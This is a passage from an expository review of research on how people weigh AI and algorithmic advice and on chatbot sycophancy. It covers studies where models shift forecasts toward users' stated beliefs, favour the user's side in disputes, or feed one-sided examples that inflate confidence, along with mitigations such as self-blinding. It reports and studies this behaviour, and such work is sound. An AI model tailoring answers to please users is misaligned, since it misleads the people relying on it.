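Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people the same advice but varied whether they attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, attributed either to an algorithm or to participants in an earlier study, and guessed again. In two more experiments, people predicted songs' positions on a music chart and how a stranger would rate a potential date. The advice was always an average of many people's estimates, so both attributions were true.

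| What people estimated | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "algorithmic" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| A stranger's view of a potential date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

If the fan starts at 70% and the model's estimate is 40%, the weights in the first row would move her estimate to 61% or 56.5%. This result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight than the algorithm's, by 0.14 on average.

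In the next experiment, people again guessed the man's weight, but the human adviser was one other participant. People gave that person's advice a weight of 0.35 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50. When a third group could choose an adviser, 75% chose the algorithm. This may be sensible, because one stranger's guess is weak evidence.

People chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgment. In a further experiment, 403 people had to estimate how a US state ranked for airline passengers, and chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. But they chose before seeing the facts about the state or making an estimate. A fan who consults a model has usually formed an opinion about the match already, so she may be less willing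 to choose the model's judgment over her own.

The last main experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed the man's weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they did not, strictly speaking, show algorithm aversion. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the professionals did worse than the online participants with algorithmic advice.

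There were only three forecasts, and the advice on one was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The professionals were also older than the online group and almost all men, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a devoted fan who thinks of herself as an expert on her team may well behave more like the professionals than the amateurs.

### Algorithm aversion

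People may trust an algorithm less after watching it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. They knew that analysts had built a statistical model for the same task. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

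People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Even people who had watched it outperform them were less likely to choose it. The same happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a GPS that sends her on a slow detour, though she soon forgets about the same detour when she chose it herself.

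Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants who saw only the model's results learned that it made mistakes, but not that their own forecasts would be worse. That justification doesn't apply to participants who saw both the model's results and their own.

These findings are compatible with algorithm appreciation because Logg and colleagues measured trust before people had any feedback. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform also either preferred it to human judgment or were indifferent. The airline experiment that produced the 66% figure repeated one of the no-feedback groups from those studies. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors.

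The two teams also measured different things. With weight on advice, people can compromise between their own estimate and the advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one source for all ten forecasts. A small loss of confidence can therefore reverse someone's choice of source, even if it would only slightly lower their weight on advice.

A football fan gets feedback after every match, and it can easily mislead her. If she counts every loss by a team given a 70% chance of winning as the model's mistake, she will soon have many reasons to distrust a good model. The admissions study did not test this, because the business students' results were percentiles rather than wins and losses, but the risk seems greater with probabilities.

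### Regaining trust

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tracked people's trust in advice over ten rounds. The 87 participants forecast river levels to decide how high to stack sandbags, using advice they were told came from an algorithm or a human expert. The first piece of advice was so bad that following it cost 30% of a participant's starting money, and the other nine were good. After the bad advice, people did not turn away from the algorithm any more than from the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight given to the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight given to the expert's.

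That estimate is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. The measure also counted a move away from the advice as if it were a move toward it. The screen showed the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so participants could see that the bad forecast was unusual. Seeing that record may explain why this study found no aversion, and it suggests that the fan could look at a model's record over a whole season before judging it on one match.

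*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This helps a fan who has news the model lacks, but she could also use the adjustment to move the forecast back toward the result she hopes for.

### Harder questions

People rely more on algorithms when a question is hard. In the first of Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting experiments, participants gave the algorithm about 0.11 more weight than the average guess of 5,000 people on easy photographs, and a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second experiment, each participant received both kinds of advice, and the source label made a reliable difference only on hard photographs. Difficulty itself had a larger effect, raising the weight on advice by about 0.15 overall in the first experiment.

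In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true count. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it supposedly came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it supposedly came from the algorithm. This resembles algorithm aversion, except that these participants were right to discount the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected a model that was still the better forecaster.

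Football fans showed the most bias in close games, which are also the hardest to predict, so they might be most willing to use a model where they most need it, but only if they recognise that the game is hard to call. Bogert and colleagues' participants were less confident about the hard photographs, whereas a fan whose hopes make an even match look like a likely win may not feel any need for help.

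### Egocentric discounting

Even people who prefer an algorithm to other advisers often trust themselves too much. Egocentric discounting is the habit of giving one's own judgment more weight relative to an adviser's than its accuracy justifies. One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Someone advised by a randomly chosen person should generally average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

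*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. So people did respond to signs of quality, but only within a narrow range. A very good adviser may deserve much more weight than 48%, and a bad one much less than 32%.

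Another experiment by Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to another person, yet underrelied on the algorithm more. They told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 participants. The average weight people gave the advice was 0.24 when they were told it came from the person and 0.34 when they were told it came from the algorithm. Logg and colleagues put the right weights at 0.5 and 1, so people fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

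Participants in such experiments often have little evidence of how good the adviser is, so their caution might be reasonable. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would help. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, judged which way it was drifting, and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer.

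The researchers built seven advisers for each participant, based on that participant's own performance. One adviser was more accurate than the participant and one was less accurate. Two others were as accurate as the participant, but one expressed more confidence and the other less. A fifth tended to be more confident when it was right, while a sixth had confidence unrelated to its accuracy. The seventh matched the participant in every respect. Participants spent 54 trials with each adviser and saw the correct answer every time. In a second experiment, participants also received a description of each adviser's strengths and weaknesses and of their own.

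Zonca and colleagues then used a statistical model to calculate the best final answer on each trial from what the participant could have known. People adjusted to the different advisers and became more accurate with advice, but they fell well short of that standard. They gave too much weight to their own answers and confidence, and they applied what they knew about an adviser inconsistently from trial to trial. Both errors persisted when people had the full descriptions, so ignorance of the adviser's quality was not the main problem.

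The shortfall was especially large with the best advisers. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the second error to admitting that an adviser knows more than you on average, but too often deciding that this case is an exception. A fan may accept that a model forecasts football better than she does and still believe that her own forecasts are better for her team. Sometimes she will be right, because she has private information, but the experiments suggest that people make this exception too readily.

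Participants in these experiments had no stake in which way the dots were moving. So if a fan moves her prediction only a third of the way toward a model's forecast, her hopes may not be the reason, since people treat most advice that way. To tell whether people give advice less weight because it is unwelcome, researchers have to compare how they respond to welcome and unwelcome advice of equal quality.

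### Advice from political opponents

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, made such a comparison for advisers people might dislike. They had 3,206 Democrats and Republicans rate the accuracy of ten nonpolitical headlines, on subjects such as diets, from 1 to 7. Participants then saw another person's rating, learned whether that person had voted for Trump or Biden, and rated the headline again. The advice always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so moving toward it was the best way to earn the bonus.

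Democrats moved less toward a Republican's rating than toward the same rating from a Democrat. The gap was about 0.08 on a measure similar to weight on advice. Republicans treated the two sources about equally.

Democrats might have disliked agreeing with a Republican, or they might have believed that Republicans were worse at the task. Zhang and Rand separated these explanations by raising the maximum bonus for the second rating from one cent to $10 for half the participants. If people were ignoring advice they knew to be good, some of them should have taken it when the bonus was larger, but the gap did not narrow. Democrats also said that their own party would do better at the task, and a larger bonus for accuracy did not change that answer. They were wrong, because the two parties' initial ratings were almost identical in accuracy.

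This mistaken belief was easy to shift. When people learned that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they moved about 19 percentage points in its favor. Zhang and Rand conclude that Democrats discounted Republican advice because they sincerely misjudged its quality. That doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since a wish to think well of their own party may have contributed to the misjudgment. The $10 may also have been too little to overcome a strong dislike.

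The result is moderately encouraging for a partisan who consults a model. If she distrusts the model because she thinks it is inaccurate, evidence of its accuracy may change her mind. But these participants had no stake in whether a claim about a diet was true, so at most they disliked the adviser rather than its advice. A fan, by contrast, may object only to a model's forecast.

### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

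People can come to see a chatbot as a political opponent. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a US experiment with 2,144 people in which ChatGPT argued with participants about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. A stronger version added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

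| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's data lean toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% and cut the share of people who abandoned the belief from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, without naming a direction, made no detectable difference. So people resisted when they thought the AI was biased against their own side, rather than simply becoming more careful with AI.

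People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which a threat to one's party prompts a search for counterarguments. But a neutral person with reason to think a source was biased would also be right to question it more closely. The effect was no larger among strong partisans, and it appeared whether or not the belief fitted the participant's party. Both results suggest that people were reacting at least partly to doubts about the source.

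The warning left most of ChatGPT's influence intact, and the experiment tested economic beliefs rather than forecasts. For voters, it mainly suggests that they can have a respectable reason to reject an unwelcome forecast. Some models have favored one party on some tasks. A Republican who has heard this can dismiss a forecast that his candidate will lose, even if the model's election forecasts are not biased toward either party.

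### Choosing an adviser who disagrees

People do not always avoid advice that goes against their inclinations. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the participant's values favored, for reasons based on those values. A second recommended the same option for other reasons. A third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option, for example by arguing that looking after a friendship also means not exhausting oneself.

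When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the first 31% of the time, the second 29% and the third 40%. The first two recommended the favored option, and the third recommended an alternative. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it rests on values they share. However, people who wanted to hear the favored option had two advisers to choose from, and those two together received 60% of the choices. If people had picked at random, the third adviser would have received 33%, so its 40% is evidence of some openness to disagreement but not of a general preference for it.

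The researchers also used the questionnaire to infer which option people favored, rather than asking them what they would do. Someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay home and work, in which case the third adviser told her what she hoped to hear. And people may like consulting an adviser without following its advice. When participants later picked advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf, they no longer preferred the dissenting adviser to the one that fully agreed with them.

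Still, the study suggests a way to present an unwelcome forecast. A fan may be more willing to consider a 40% forecast if the explanation covers things she cares about, such as the fitness of her team's best players, than if it cites only the odds. This is a guess, because nobody in the study received a forecast.

### The missing test

None of these experiments measured how much weight fans or voters give to a model's forecast about their own side. That would be the most direct test of whether a model can correct a partisan's beliefs, and the other evidence is a poor substitute. The voters Tappin and colleagues studied in 2016 responded more to welcome than to unwelcome evidence, but that evidence came from polls, not a model. Donkor and colleagues' football fans stayed optimistic after seeing professional oddsmakers' forecasts, but their optimism could reflect either hope or ordinary egocentric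 discounting.

To test this directly, researchers would ask fans how likely their team is to win, then randomly show them a real model forecast some distance above or below their estimate. They would then compare how much weight fans gave to the higher and lower forecasts. They would need to include neutral spectators of the same matches, because a low forecast might seem less plausible to everyone. They would also need some fans who expect their team to lose, to separate desire from prior belief as Tappin and colleagues did.

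Even a modest difference in weights would bias forecasts. Suppose a fan's forecasts and a model's are both unbiased, and the model's are 15 points above hers half the time and 15 points below the other half. If she gives the welcome forecasts a weight of 0.6 and the unwelcome ones 0.4, she moves up by 9 points or down by 6. Her forecasts end up 1.5 points too high on average.

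## Does the model tell people what they hope to hear?

A fan who weighs every forecast sensibly can still end up too hopeful if the model has already shifted its forecast toward the result she wants. The model can only do this if it has some indication of which side she supports, and people often give one in the question itself.

### How a question reveals the wish

"I'm sure we'll win on Saturday" shows which team the speaker supports and which answer would please her, whereas "What are the visitors' chances on Saturday?" does not. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which seems to reward agreement. Leading questions are common even when the stakes are high. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, found many of them among people looking for treatment recommendations.

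In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions of the same claim or its opposite. Three models replied, and two models graded the replies for agreement, flattery and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored about 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. Part of the gap between questions and assertions probably comes from the measure, since a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, but that doesn't explain the differences among the assertions.

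Newer models resist some leading questions but not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The questions covered both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. Older models tended to agree more often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?"; newer models tended to agree less often. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. The model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the question ended in "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on a choice. So a fan who sees a model resist "We'll win, right?" can't assume that it will ignore her loyalties when she states them another way.

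The clue may also come from earlier in the conversation. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the context. Similarly, if a fan asked about season tickets an hour ago, the model may infer which team she supports even if her question now is neutral.

Sycophancy also varies by subject. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude models for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures suggest that an average across all subjects can hide a much higher rate in some of them, although the conversations weren't requests for forecasts.

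### Her belief or anyone's?

A model that raises its forecast after a user states her opinion may be flattering her, or it may be treating her opinion as evidence, since she could know something relevant. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by asking models for the same probability in three ways. The first version of the question included no opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believed that the outcome would happen, and in the third, the user believed it. If a model treats opinions only as evidence, the user's opinion should raise its forecast no more than the stranger's does.

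Atwell and colleagues measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p, so that shifts from low and high starting probabilities are comparable. The table shows how each model's average shift would change a forecast of 40%.

| Model | No opinion | A third party believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 48% | 50% |
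| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 40% | 46% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 40% | 38% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 40% | 39% | 68% |

All six models moved further for the user than for the third party. The difference was about 2 points for Claude and GPT-4o-mini, but 16 points or more for the two Llama models, which are small enough to run on a laptop. By this strict definition, the commercial models were only slightly sycophantic.

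The fan should still worry about the whole 10-point rise in GPT-4o-mini's forecast when the user expressed a belief, even though most of it would have occurred for a stranger's belief too. If her belief comes from hope, the model has used her hope as evidence. Even if it comes from real knowledge, the forecast now includes her opinion, so she will count that opinion twice when she combines the forecast with her own view.

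Atwell and colleagues also checked whether sycophancy made the models' probabilities less consistent. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen. They then used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to calculate what the model's forecast should have been given those answers. Sycophancy generally increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence. When the model had underreacted, the user's opinion often happened to push its forecast closer to the calculated figure.

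The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. None were about sport or elections, and stronger models have since appeared. The study also tested stated beliefs, not hopes. A fan who writes "I hope we win" gives the model no evidence, so any rise in its forecast would be easier to interpret than a change after a stated belief.

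### Models that play a partisan

A user can also ask the model to take a side, for example by answering as a fellow supporter. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave eight models eight identities based on political and social characteristics. The models then had to tell true headlines from false ones and interpret numerical scientific evidence, two tasks from studies of human motivated reasoning.

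Models assigned an identity were up to 9% worse than models without one at telling true headlines from false. Those given a political identity were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the correct answer suited that identity. Typical effects were smaller. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

A model has no team or party to be loyal to, so any partisan bias it shows may simply reproduce how partisans write. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on base models, without the assigned identities that Dash and colleagues used. The models did not behave as people are expected to, so the bias may come from the assigned identity.

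Assigning a model an identity can also interfere with how it responds to new facts. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared models playing members of various groups with people who had taken part in a deliberative event. After a briefing, the models did not revise their opinions the way the people had. The study attributes this to "self-sycophancy", in which the model conforms to its assigned identity instead of reasoning from the new information. Some of the difference may arise because the people also discussed the issues in groups and questioned experts, while the models mainly just received the briefing. Still, a fan who wants a forecast has good reason to word the question neutrally.

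### Evidence that can only confirm

Sycophancy can mislead a fan even if every fact the model gives her is true. Suppose favourable team news is 1.5 times as likely to appear if her team is going to win as if it isn't. She starts out 70% confident of a win, asks the model why her team will win, and gets three favourable facts. If she treats them as a fair sample of the news, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 three times and reaches 89%. But the model would have found three favourable facts whatever the team's real chances, so she should have stayed near 70%.

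*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. A person has beliefs p(h) about which hypothesis h is true, picks one hypothesis h* according to those beliefs, and mentions it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example d drawn from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws d from p(d | h*), as though the person's hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

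Across many such people, the chance of seeing a particular example is the sum of p(d | h*)p(h*) over all the hypotheses they might have mentioned. This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

average new belief in h = Σ [p(d | h)p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = Σ p(d | h)p(h) = p(h)

If a first clue makes one explanation 70% likely and another 30% likely, the group's average belief is still 70% and 30% after the chat, so the group has learned nothing. But someone who keeps receiving examples generated from her own hypothesis becomes steadily more certain of it. This can happen in the model even if nobody engages in motivated reasoning. People only have to mistake the examples for a fair sample.

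To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

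| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot (last row) produced results much like those of the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable, since about 70% of them still had the wrong answer. A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. A flattering tone therefore seems to matter less than which examples the chatbot provides.

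The comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences was exploratory, although the difference is too large to be due to chance. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating. The bigger limitation is that everyone used a chatbot. People working alone on this puzzle also tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary chatbot made participants worse at it.

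Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied opinions that people care about more. In three experiments, 3,285 Americans discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the design of the first two experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some people talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to validate their views and some to one instructed to challenge them. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

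Short conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the challenging one did the opposite. The third experiment separated facts from validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In the number puzzle, too, the choice of examples mattered more than praise. People considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so they had little reason to discount one-sided facts from the validating one.

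### Slanted advice that narrows disagreement

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included forecasting the stock market, estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger and judging an economic policy. Other researchers had assembled the set for a different purpose, so the tasks are less likely to have been chosen to produce a particular result.

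In each task, participants first indicated which way they were leaning, for example toward sending a stranger a lot of money or very little. They then either decided straight away, talked for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident about their leaning. Each participant went through all three conditions, in different tasks. The opening message to the chatbot stated their leaning, though they could edit it.

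The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. If participants had taken what it said at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

People with opposing leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than people who had no chat. Those leaning toward the higher answer moved down 0.11, and those leaning toward the lower answer moved up 0.10. Without a chat, the two groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversation closed about a fifth of the gap. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed even weak statistical evidence of divergence. In tasks with a correct answer, people also became more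 accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

Sycophancy still reduced the convergence. The chatbot with the added instruction was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. But even this chatbot did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

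This result surprised most specialists. Of 249 researchers who predicted it for the ordinary chatbot, 82% expected divergence, and only 10% expected as much convergence as Conlon and Schwardmann found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have drawn attention to the risk of sycophancy by asking respondents to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large majority.

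Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the chatbot in the experiment was more one-sided than nearly three-quarters of them. The slant has not grown significantly since 2024.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to people expecting the slant and allowing for it. If a fan knows that about six in ten arguments will favour her team whatever its chances, seeing six in ten gives her no reason for hope, and seeing five in ten is bad news. In their theoretical model, people who judge the slant correctly recover the information in the advice, and only an unexpected amount of sycophancy misleads them. In Batista and Griffiths' model, people don't allow for the slant. This difference largely explains why Batista and Griffiths' theory predicts false confidence while Conlon and Schwardmann's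 predicts learning.

There is some evidence that people allow for a chatbot's tendency to tell them what they hope to hear. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches people about this tendency. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues who considered a validating chatbot unbiased evidently weren't correcting much for its slant. People may discount a chatbot's enthusiasm about a tax estimate more readily than its agreement with them about abortion.

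### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from studies comparing the ordinary chatbot with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes. The harm in those experiments came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic.

| Study | Ordinary chatbot compared with | Result |
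|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Far fewer people found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Opposite leanings moved closer together |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | No effect on political attitudes |

These results can all be true, because an ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice and much worse than an unbiased source. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that sycophantic replies made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study compared these replies with those of an AI designed not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show what would have happened without any AI. A football fan has a free and nearly unbiased alternative in the bookmaker's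 odds, so the comparison with a better source is more relevant to her, and it is less favourable to an ordinary chatbot.

Findings on strongly sycophantic chatbots still conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, they left people about where they would have been without a chat, while in political conversations they made attitudes more extreme. The instructions differed, but so did how strongly people felt. A participant who leans toward sending a stranger $2 formed that preference a minute earlier and loses little by changing it. Someone with a settled view on abortion is more attached to it, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is involved.

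A third study suggests that moderate policy opinions fall in between. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model, ranging from objective to extremely sycophantic. People changed their opinions about as often with each version, with no significant difference, but the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce their confidence. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

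Most of the 30 tasks had no right answer, so moving toward the other group's view was not necessarily an improvement. If two rival fans' estimates of their own teams' chances of winning add up to more than 100%, some convergence must reduce their total error, but the model could still leave both fans too hopeful. All these conversations were also short, and nobody has studied fans using a chatbot over a whole season. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week experiment and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

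### Hiding the user's side from the model

Instructing the model not to flatter can fail or overcorrect. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, with a full account from each side. The model had to choose a winner. Each account was sometimes labelled "my side" and sometimes "their side", and nothing else changed.

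Both models tested, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, favoured whichever account belonged to the user. For GPT-4.1, labelling an account as the user's had an average effect of 9.3 on the log-odds scale, enough to take a party's chance of winning from about 1% to 99%. The models had to answer in one word, so a probability forecast might not swing as far. Telling the models not to be sycophantic had little effect on Qwen and made GPT-4.1 significantly biased against the user. Both models were still biased toward the user when asked to answer as if they didn't know which side was the user's.

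Christian and Mazor then replaced the labels with "Person D" and "Person Q", sent the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, and showed the copy's verdict to the original model. This reduced the bias much more than any instruction did. Some bias remained because the original model sometimes overruled the copy, more often when the copy had decided against the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of verdicts in the user's favour and 76% of the others. The models also seldom consulted a copy unprompted in these disputes, and often left out necessary information when they did. A developer who wants a neutral forecast would do better to show the user the blinded copy's answer directly.

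Dubois and colleagues found a similar but simpler method. One model rewrote the user's assertion as a question and passed only the question to a second model, whose answers were much less sycophantic than those of a model told not to be sycophantic. Using a single model for both steps also worked better than that instruction, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because the original assertion was still in its context. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly.

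A fan can do much of this herself by opening a new conversation, turning off any stored memory and asking for the probability of each result without saying which one she wants. One participant in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) described a similar habit of asking open questions with no hint of a preferred answer. The fan can still share private information without revealing whom she supports, for example by writing "the visitors' goalkeeper is ill" instead of "our goalkeeper is ill".

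Training can also help, though it may not solve the fan's problem. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on examples of its own most consistent probabilities. Before training, a user's belief shifted the model's forecast by 1.16 log-odds more than a third party's belief did. Training reduced that difference to 0.12, which made the model much less sycophantic by the study's definition. But the difference shrank partly because the model became much more responsive to third parties' beliefs. The fan's own opinion would still inflate her forecast, raising it from 40% to 59%, compared with 68% before training.

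Developers may hesitate to make their models more objective if users dislike the result. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark tests, the objective version answered 82% of factual questions correctly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. They did not prefer the extra-sycophantic versions to the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated added sycophancy slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem content with roughly the amount of agreement they already get, so companies have little commercial reason to increase or remove it.

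Hiding the fan's side from the model removes only the bias that comes from knowing it. If training has left the model too optimistic about one party or team, it will still be too optimistic. She can check whether knowing her side biases the model by asking in several fresh conversations, posing as a supporter of her own team in half of them and of the opponent in the other half. If the model gives her team a 46% chance on average in the first group and 38% in the second, its forecast shifts by about 8 points depending on which team she says she supports.

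## Has AI advice been shown to reduce biased judgment?

A fan can get a neutral forecast from an AI by not telling it which team she supports, but she may still not use it to correct her own hopeful estimate. Trials that compare people's judgments with and without AI advice could show whether she would. Most of them measure accuracy, which can improve for many reasons, or errors such as anchoring, which people make even when they don't care what the answer is. Only a few come close to testing motivated reasoning, and none of those asked fans or voters how likely their own side was to win.

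### Forecasts on questions without a favourite

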